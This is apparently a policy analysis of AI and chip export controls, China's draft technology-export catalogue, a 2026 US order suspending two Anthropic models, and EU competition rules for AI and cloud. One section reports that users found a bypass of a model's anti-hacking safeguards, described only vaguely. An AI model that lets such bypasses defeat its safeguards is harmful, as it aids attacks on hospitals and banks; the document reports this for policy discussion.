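The government collects the 25 per cent as an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they enter the United States for testing, and Nvidia can then send them to China. The government imposed the tariff under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. It has therefore cited national security to justify both controlling the chip's export and taxing its import on the way to China.

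Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". On this argument, a complete ban gives Huawei a protected home market and the money to improve its chips, while limited sales keep Chinese engineers dependent on Nvidia's software and help pay for American research. Officials added that Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. Lutnick had also described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, but that defence does not work for the far stronger H200.

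Critics replied that if a chip helps China's army design weapons, it helps just as much after the US Treasury has taken a quarter of the price. Moolenaar warned in August 2025 that the H20 deal would set a precedent by giving the government an incentive to grant licences. Lawyers objected that the 2018 Act forbids fees for export licence applications and that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Collecting the H200 money as an import tariff looks like an attempt to avoid both objections.

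The dependence argument is a genuine security argument, and a government could reasonably act on it, but it does not support the fee. If Chinese buyers pay the fee, American chips become less attractive compared with Huawei's, and if Nvidia pays it, the company has less money for research. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore want to sell the H200 without a fee. The fee should not satisfy someone who thinks the chip is dangerous either, because they should refuse to sell it at any price.

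### Controls in trade talks

The government has also used its controls to bargain. Lutnick linked the return of the H20 in July 2025 to a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need.

That September the Bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that those companies own by half or more. This closed a loophole that let blacklisted companies buy through subsidiaries. Six weeks later, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the change until 9 November 2026, while China suspended its newest rare-earth controls. Commerce has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

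The government can defend this exchange as accepting one security risk to reduce another, since fighter jets and missiles contain rare earths. However, the subsidiaries could evade the blacklist as easily after the meeting as before it. Commerce can still call the loophole a threat, but foreign governments now know that it will leave the loophole open in return for a good enough offer. If officials expect to bargain over a control, they would do better to state from the start what conduct by the other side would end it, so that a suspension would follow from the reason for the control.

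### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can rent them abroad. It can, for example, send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without any chip entering China. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, written before the new rule, argued that the Bureau lacked a clear legal framework for cloud access, and discussed a bill to provide one.

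The interim final rule of 16 November 2026 deals with this problem by regulating the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Because the rule includes the phrase "wherever located", it covers a data centre in Norway that rents to a Beijing company, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

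Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, combined across data centres that work as one. That is about 760 H100 chips. Even at full theoretical speed, they would need about five months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule's threshold therefore covers customers far smaller than the leading laboratories. The Bureau can reply that it is also worried about running models, and that a cyberattack does not need a record-breaking training run.

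The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already supplied such companies before publication have 90 days from 19 November (until 17 February 2027) to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will review applications case by case, so they might succeed. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

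Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The concern has some basis, since Johnson reports that US policymakers were examining Megaspeed, a company involved in $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. But The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complained that the Bureau never explained why it had listed Brazil. Its best guess was a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok, whose founding company is Chinese, plans a large data centre.

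The rule tightens the duties of foreign chip factories as well. They must presume that an advanced chip is subject to control unless they can show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer is in certain countries. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

The data-centre control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what people see. Suggesting videos is less dangerous than designing weapons, but the same chips can do both, so the exception depends on the data centre knowing what its customer is running. The exception applies only to the data-centre control, so it would not by itself exempt a project in Brazil from the new country requirement.

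The other exception lets companies with an American parent receive chips in the five countries without the new licence, provided that the exporter meets reporting requirements. American cloud companies still face the data-centre control if they rent to Chinese customers. Washington can punish an American parent more easily than a Malaysian one, which is a fair security reason for treating them differently. But a Japanese or German company building in the same country needs a licence, although its government is an ally, so the exception gives American firms a commercial advantage. This advantage would be stronger evidence of economic rivalry if the Bureau took a long time to license allied companies than if it approved them routinely, which would suggest concern about diversion.

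### Who can check the rule

The rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment only afterwards, until 19 January 2027. The 2018 Act allows this because it exempts export controls from most ordinary federal rulemaking procedures, including the usual review in court. Urgency is a reasonable reason for skipping prior comment on a measure against stockpiling, because advance notice would have given buyers time to stock up. It is less convincing for this rule, because the problem of rented chips had been publicly known for at least two years.

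The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Because the Treasury secretary has led trade talks with China, one way to judge the rule is to see whether it, too, becomes part of a deal.

### Allies that followed

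Chip factories depend on machines made in Japan and the Netherlands. After talks with Washington in January 2023, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The Netherlands did the same in September for some lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and widened its controls in September 2024 and April 2025.

Both governments gave security as their reason, and neither named China in its rules. Japan spoke of preventing military use. This narrower reason let the two countries cooperate without endorsing the American aim of keeping a lead. Because both had their own controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) exempted their exports when it extended American licensing to more foreign-made equipment.

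### The newly listed countries

Malaysia has the most at stake among the five. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly $100 billion of investment in its data centres since 2021. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the US rules. He also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify 117 approved projects of the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A day later a deputy minister promised to review shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

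Malaysia's willingness to act against smuggling has not been enough. By 1 December it was asking the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips because it lacked proper records of its own, as CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported. Under the American rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia's difficulty suggests that the Bureau will need a way to tell a government that tolerates smuggling from one that cannot detect it.

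On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on what Malaysia would accept in trade negotiations with Washington. Malaysia would agree that American companies making chips there could export them only to the United States, but it would reject terms that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia is hedging by cooperating where American companies are involved while keeping its Chinese investors.

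The first reactions elsewhere were more cautious. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported on 17 November that Singapore was reviewing the rule. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that Brazil's government was assessing the impact. Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026) pointed to a supercomputer that the Brazilian state plans to buy, as well as private data centres. A government that needs US permission to buy a supercomputer has a strong reason to look for a second supplier.

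### China's response

China's commerce ministry has repeatedly complained that the United States overstretches the concept of national security and abuses export controls. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and opened an antitrust case against Nvidia two years later.

China's most effective response has been to control mineral exports. It dominates world production of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and began to require export licences for them in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it announced rules that would have required licences even for some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. China suspended these rules after the Trump–Xi meeting, and it also suspended the December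 2024 ban for a year.

China justified these measures by its own national security. Its October 2025 rules closely resembled the American ones, controlling foreign-made goods and applying special scrutiny to sales for advanced chips and military AI. This similarity weakens China's complaint as a matter of principle. It also shows how a broad security reason can work against the country that first uses it, since American officials could hardly object that a rule on foreign-made goods went too far when they had one themselves.

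China has also tried to replace American chips. In May 2024 it set up a third state investment fund for semiconductors, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, and Huawei has become the main domestic supplier of AI processors. China set up the first such fund in 2014, eight years before the start of the controls that critics blame for this effort, though the controls probably sped it up. Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of the H20 is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's plan, because China's government can limit its companies' dependence on American chips even when Washington is willing to sell them.

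## Judging national security limits on access to AI models

A company can let people use an AI model while keeping the weights on its own servers. Lawmakers wrote export controls for goods that cross a border and for technical knowledge that one person passes to another, so officials who want to control the use of a model first have to decide what the company is exporting. The United States and China decided this differently in 2026. The US Commerce Department required a licence before a foreigner could chat with either of two American models, while China's commerce ministry proposed rules that do not cover chatting and apply when the technology itself passes to someone abroad.

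### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) explained that Fable is a limited version of Mythos 5, a stronger model that the company had offered only to selected users because of its hacking ability. Fable has safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Before the launch, testers from the company, the American and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. Axios reported, according to 9to5Mac, that the Trump administration had tried and failed to stop the release.

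Officials then learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass.

Commerce's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a licence for the "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of both models, which barred access by every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers but kept older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

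The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Later that month, Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the restrictions on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

### Nationality as the trigger

Anyone who knew the bypass could use it, so a user's nationality was a poor measure of the risk. Harvard Law Review notes that the order used the export regulations' definition of a foreign person, which excludes lawful residents of the United States and companies incorporated there. A Russian citizen with American permanent residence could have kept using Fable under the order, but a security engineer at a British hospital could not.

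The order also did not fit the military-intelligence rule that Commerce cited as its legal basis. The rule applies to a defined set of countries, but the letter covered citizens of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. If Commerce had limited the order to those countries, Canadians and Japanese could have kept their access, at least in principle.

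One argument for restricting access by nationality is that American police can arrest an American who misuses a model but can rarely reach a foreign intelligence officer. A government might therefore leave domestic hackers to the criminal law. This does not explain why the order covered a foreign student in Ohio, whom American police can also arrest. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, who might have helped repair the safeguards.

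The exemption for trusted partners came closer to addressing the problem, because a vetted defender is a safer user than an anonymous one, whatever their nationalities. Officials granted the exemption for the stronger model, which suggests that they were more worried about unknown users than about the model itself. But Commerce did not publish its criteria, so a security company that wanted the same access could not know how to qualify.

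Anthropic could not apply the order's citizenship criterion because an online service rarely knows its customers' citizenship, even if it can estimate their location from their internet connections. An order based on location would have been easier to follow, though foreigners could have evaded it by disguising their connections.

### Whether a chat reply is an export

The letter covered sending the model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign national. Both restrictions make sense when applied to the model's weights. If Anthropic sent a copy of the weights to a data centre in London, it would be exporting the model. Letting a foreign engineer work directly with the weights in California would probably be a "release" of technology, which counts as a deemed export.

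Chatting with Fable is harder to fit into these categories. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a release, and that potential access does not count because it reveals nothing. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and by that reasoning a chat with Fable is one too.

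Commerce's best reply is that access begins to look like a transfer of technology if enough of a model's answers can pass on its abilities. In a process called distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work out the source code from it.

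The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can automate distillation across many accounts. Still, the risk of distillation justifies limits on bulk users, not a licence requirement for a tourist who asks Fable to recommend a restaurant.

Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop an item the regulations already control. This theory would avoid the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would also fit the reported fault better, since the harm would lie in what the model produced. However, Commerce's letter placed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention particular answers.

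Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations exempt software already in wide circulation and the company said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Those people could use Fable but never had a copy, which weakens the defence.

Other American powers fit no better:

- The sanctions power lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners more broadly, and the Treasury has already used it to stop companies providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the private "is informed" letter.
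- Executive Order 13873, on foreign threats to American information technology, deals with imports.
- The export control list could have had an entry for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created one if the Trump administration had kept it. Such an entry would in any case have controlled the weights and left open the question about chatting.

On this evidence, Commerce had fairly firm authority over copies of the models but weak authority over conversations with them. A customer's lawsuit of 23 June also raised this point.

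### The case for the order

Commerce had almost no other way to act quickly. The American car safety regulator can order a manufacturer to recall a defective car, but no federal agency has a similar power over AI models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI. The administration's earlier failure to stop the release, if Axios reported it correctly, also suggests that the government had few other options.

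The officials also had to decide before they could be certain. If the bypass had worked as widely as they feared, criminals could have used Fable to find unknown flaws in hospital or banking software within days, and an attack, unlike a suspension, cannot be reversed. Anthropic itself had warned at Fable's launch that someone would probably find a universal bypass one day. There was also a reason for secrecy, since a public letter describing the technique would have taught it to attackers.

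The known evidence for the order was thin. Anthropic reported that GPT-5.5 and other models had the same ability, and that defenders used it every day. If so, the order took little away from attackers and deprived defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. The company had an obvious interest in making these claims, but Commerce could have answered them without describing the bypass, for example by stating whether the bypass gave users any ability that other models lacked.

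Just Security recommended that Commerce publish guidance on what the threat is, what steps would remove it, and whether other companies' models might face the same treatment. Without such guidance, some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February, though nobody has proved this. Urgency justifies the first few days of the order much better than the following two weeks, when officials could have given the company their evidence in writing.

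### Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the letter, gives the government access to developers' most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. It also claims that the administration raised investment in AI by "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers, as Just Security noted.

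Officials have good reasons to classify the test that decides which models the framework covers. A published set of hacking problems would reveal which attacks the agency considers important, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed chips to stay just under the published export limits.

The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the rest of the process, including which agency runs it, how long a review may take, and what happens when a developer disagrees. It has not done so. In October, Conner's list of open questions included who has access to the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

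The question about foreign governments matters to America's allies. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If the framework prevented such tests, Britain would have to rely on American officials' judgment of models that British hospitals and banks use.

OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The system is voluntary, so the company could have refused, but it had seen what could happen to a model that worried officials and had reason to think carefully before refusing. Conner describes the result as a "de facto" licensing system.

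The voluntary system favours the government more than a licensing law would. A law would normally set out criteria and a deadline, and a refused applicant could appeal, whereas a company that agrees to a request has no refusal to appeal against. The framework raises few questions of legality because the government has not formally ordered anything, but it does badly on fair process. A voluntary review is quick to set up, however, and officials can adapt it as models change without waiting for Congress.

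### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU also has power over models already on the market, under published rules. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the EU's panel of independent experts. The Commission can request source code and access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

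If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The nationality of the provider or user is irrelevant. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines and cancel or reduce them.

This procedure answers most of the complaints about the June order, but it is slower. If an EU official had heard on a Friday afternoon about a bypass in Fable, an evaluation would probably have taken weeks, and the model would have stayed online in the meantime unless the company agreed to act. The AI Office could enforce these powers only from 2 August 2026, and they have barely been used, so nobody yet knows how the EU would act in an emergency.

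A statute could combine speed with fair process by letting officials suspend a model immediately for a short period, such as ten days, and requiring them to show the company their evidence and get a court's approval for any extension. Under such a law, Commerce could have acted as quickly as it did on 12 June, but it would have had to justify continuing the restriction for the rest of the month.

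### China's Announcement No. 48

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only after a review. Its commerce and science ministries have revised it several times since 2001. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the July 2025 version added battery technologies in which China believed it led the world.

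On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed a much larger addition in Announcement No. 48. The state news agency's website, 新华网 (Xinhua), carries the full text in *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The draft lists 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The main AI entries are as follows.

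| Technology | Banned | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", and models that meet a test of size or ability |
| AI agents | High-performing agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that meet tests of planning, teamwork or use of tools |
| Cybersecurity | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software flaws |
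| Chips and clusters | None | Design of some AI processors and memory chips, and fast connections for large clusters |

In Chinese data law, "core data" is data that bears on national security, the foundations of the economy and major public interests, and "important data" is one grade below it. A small model trained on core data would fall under the ban, so this part of the list protects the data more than the model.

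*跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, describes the tests of size and ability. A large model needs a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. The agent tests cover, for example, systems that can split a job into 20 or more steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or use at least 200 outside tools, if they also reach set rates of accuracy or success.

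Three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking test therefore catches efficient models that a test of size alone would miss. It also partly solves the problem of outdated thresholds, because the top ten changes as technology improves.

A ranking is a strange way to measure danger, because a Chinese model can fall out of the top ten and lose its restriction when foreign competitors release better models, even though its abilities haven't changed. A ranking measures how far ahead a model is, which suits economic rivalry better than safety. Which models are restricted also depends on the ranking officials use, since a model that does well on coding tests may do badly on others.

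### What counts as an export in China

The commerce ministry answered questions about the draft on the day it was published, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reprinted the answers in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A foreigner who uses a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface does not receive the technology, so the company needs no licence. The same goes for small versions that run on a user's own device.

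However, a Chinese company exports the technology if it installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers. A bank in Jakarta could use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet without paperwork, but Baidu would need a licence to install the model in the bank's own data centre. A company that runs the model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as the company applies.

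The ministry's approach is close to the Harvard Law Review's reading of American law, in which access to a model is a service. It leaves a gap that the Commerce Department was trying to close, because the draft controls on large models would not stop a foreign intelligence officer from using a restricted Chinese model through its programming interface or trying to distil it. But Chinese companies could keep selling to their existing foreign customers without checking their nationality.

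The draft treats open-weight models most leniently. It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business publication Caixin (财新网), reported that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences. The draft therefore has little effect on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are open, while ERNIE 5.0 is closed and gets neither benefit.

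### Three reasons in one statement

The ministry cited national security, misuse and human control together to justify the AI controls. It warned that if hostile groups obtained technology that generates malicious code, they could attack critical infrastructure and endanger both China's security and humanity's. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), an AP report, gives the English version of the ministry's aims as "preventing misuse and abuse, and ensuring that AI remains under human control". The ministry's first heading was that AI should be *anquan* and controllable. *Anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a Chinese official who uses it does not have to choose between them.

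A reader can still check which reason fits each entry. National security explains the bans on models trained on core data and on agents built for defence. Misuse explains the ban on technology that writes malicious code, and it fits this ban better than it fit the American order, because the dangerous ability itself triggers the ban.

Preventing misuse does not explain the controls on large models. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to criminals anywhere, yet publication gets an automatic licence, while a sale to one foreign bank needs a full review. Keeping AI under human control is the least convincing explanation. An export licence does not change how a Chinese company runs its agents at home, and people could lose control of an agent in Shenzhen as easily as in Singapore.

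The controls on large models make more sense if China wants to keep ownership of its best closed models and AI companies while its open models spread abroad. The Manus case supports this reading. Manus, an AI agent company, developed its product in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over. 荣 considers the case an important cause of the new controls.

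The solar entries suggest the same thing. The ministry argued that solar technology has growing uses in space and defence, but one entry covers polysilicon factories whose production lines can make 30,000 tonnes a year or more, a measure of industrial scale that has little military use. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who described the aim as protecting national security and preventing the outflow of core technologies.

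None of this makes the stated reasons false. The ministry openly named support for open source as a consideration alongside security, and governments often pursue several aims in one list. But the entry on malicious code offers a foreign government more basis for cooperating with China on misuse than the other entries do.

### Registration, comments and the final version

The draft controls do not bind anyone yet, but a registration duty has applied since 16 October. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must register the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price on a ministry website. This includes exports already begun but not finished. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases where the technology's owner or controller becomes foreign, which is roughly what would have happened to Manus. Companies must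 judge for themselves whether their technology is listed.

So far the duty seems light. A week after the announcement, 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open-source releases and foreign licensing. A source this close to the government has reason to reassure investors, but foreign developers were waiting for the models and would probably have noticed a problem at either company.

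The public could comment until 15 November. The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue, and the registration duty lasts until the revised version takes effect. The ministry consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies before publication. According to the commentary, two lawyers who took part said officials had adjusted some of the AI tests after companies raised concerns.

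The Chinese draft compares well with the American letter on fair process, because companies could read the tests and object to them before any licence requirement applied. But once the rules are final, the ministry will decide who gets a licence, and the announcement does not mention any appeal. An American company that receives a secret letter can at least ask an independent court to strike it down.

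### Foreign reactions and sovereign models

The Chinese announcement led investors and policy researchers abroad to ask whether China was ending AI exports. The ministry replied that most AI technology would remain free to export and that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country. The state-linked commentary contrasted this with the United States, which it accused of sorting countries into blocs, citing the AI Diffusion Rule.

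The contrast is partly fair. The draft's tests concern data, size, ability and use, not the buyer's nationality, but its exceptions favour some countries. The ministry promised easier terms for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, so a government's relations with Beijing will affect how easily it can get restricted technology.

The June order alarmed America's allies more because it cut off access they already had. It strengthened the argument for "sovereign" models, which a country's own institutions train and can run without a foreign company's permission. Several countries had already started work on such models. India chose the company Sarvam to build a national language model in April 2025, South Korea selected five teams for a similar project that August, and Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus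 in September.

These projects give a country control over a model, but so far not a leading one. Apertus is far weaker than Fable, and a country that wants to close the gap needs large numbers of advanced chips, most of which come from Nvidia. Under the chip rule of November 2026, exporters also need an American licence to send such chips to Malaysia or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company. A sovereign model therefore protects a country better against a sudden cut-off than against a long dispute with Washington.

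Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative, and most of the strongest ones are Chinese. China's draft makes this option slightly less certain because future open releases would need a licence. The ministry says it will grant these licences automatically, but a later government could start refusing them. That would not affect the weights Chinese developers have already published. A foreign ministry worried about both suppliers could download the best open models now, test them, and store copies on its own computers, where neither Washington nor Beijing could switch them off.

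## Judging a restriction justified by competition

A restriction justified by competition may aim to restrain dominant companies, as competition law does, or to help a country's own companies against foreign rivals. These aims can conflict. An American official might have reason to break up Google under competition law, but also reason to leave it alone because it competes with Chinese companies.

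Competition law applies regardless of how dangerous an AI system is. A competition authority would ignore a tiny company with a dangerous model, but it could regulate a cloud company just for making it hard for customers to leave.

### The gatekeeper tests

EU law bans companies from abusing a dominant position. To enforce the ban, the European Commission has to define the market, show that the company dominates it and prove the abuse, which can take years. In 2010 it opened a case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. It fined the company in 2017, and Google lost its last appeal in 2024.

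The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", large companies that control how other businesses reach customers online. It covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, messaging apps, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A company must meet three requirements to count as a gatekeeper, and the European Commission presumes that it does if it reaches certain numerical thresholds.

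| Requirement | Figures |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
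| Entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that its circumstances are exceptional. Once designated, it has six months to comply, or it risks fines of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

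The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after investigating matters such as how hard it is for customers to switch. This stops companies from avoiding the rules by staying just under the thresholds, but a company close to them cannot be sure from its own accounts that it is exempt.

Company size is a better criterion for restrictions justified by competition than for those justified by safety, because a company usually needs to be large to shut out its rivals. Large companies can still face strong competitors, so the right to argue against designation matters.

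### AI assistants

When the European Commission reviewed the Digital Markets Act in April 2026, it had designated seven gatekeepers with 23 services, none of them an AI assistant or a cloud service. According to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the main issues respondents raised were AI and cloud computing, and many wanted the Act to cover them more fully. The Commission decided the Act did not need amending.

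The Act already applies to AI inside a designated service, such as AI-written answers in Google Search. Gatekeepers need users' consent to combine personal data from different services, and the Commission has raised with them how this duty applies to the data they use for AI models. In January 2026 it opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do to give rival AI services access to Android and to share its search data.

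The Act applies less clearly to a separate chatbot such as ChatGPT. It defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that only answers questions does not obviously fit this definition, but one that books hotels does. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, argues that the European Commission cannot designate a company for its AI alone unless the product fits one of the listed services. The Commission accepts that the listed services matter, and promises in its *DMA Review* to assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants.

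OpenAI is large enough to be a plausible candidate. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that investors value it at several times €75 billion and that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. The main obstacle is therefore the definition, which will fit better as chatbots carry out more tasks in other companies' services. On 8 December 2026, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, signalled more investigations into AI, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026).

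The Commission has already designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which concerns risks such as illegal content. It classed the chatbot as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. The Act's threshold is also 45 million users, but it imposes duties such as risk assessments and independent audits and does not require OpenAI to open its service to rivals.

### Cloud services

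AI developers that do not own data centres usually rent computing power from a cloud provider. On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers, the first in cloud computing. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that neither had met the usual numerical thresholds. Cloud companies mostly sign contracts with businesses, so their individual users are hard to count.

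The Commission used its power to designate companies that fall below the thresholds. It found that AWS and Microsoft Azure are the EU's largest cloud providers, that other companies depend heavily on them, and that their proprietary technology makes switching difficult. It added that their large investments in AI were reinforcing this dependence. The investigation took just over a year, and both companies received preliminary findings in June, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

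By June 2027 Amazon and Microsoft must let customers move their data out continuously and in real time. They also must not restrict customers from switching between software that runs on their clouds. An AI company that trained its model on Azure should then find it easier to move to a European provider. However, lawmakers wrote few of the Act's other duties with cloud services in mind, and some, such as the duty to share search data, are irrelevant to them. The Commission is still investigating whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing.

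Kirkwood also mentions a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that disrupted hospitals, schools and police. The outage is a good argument against depending on one supplier, but it concerns resilience rather than competition. A hospital could pay a fair price, be free to leave at any time and still lose access to its records for three days. A government that wants to prevent this needs a rule on backup systems as well as one on switching.

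### Meta's terms for rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses that use WhatsApp to reach customers. From January 2026, the new terms barred companies whose main product was an AI assistant. A bank could still use a chatbot to answer its customers, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT as a contact. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained in the app.

Italy's competition authority had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was abusing its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It extended the case to the new terms in November, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them while the investigation continued. The Commission opened its own investigation that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area.

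The Commission had already designated WhatsApp under the Digital Markets Act, but the Act's rules on messaging apps require WhatsApp to work with other messaging services and do not mention AI assistants. The Commission therefore used ordinary competition law, which its review describes as an option for new practices.

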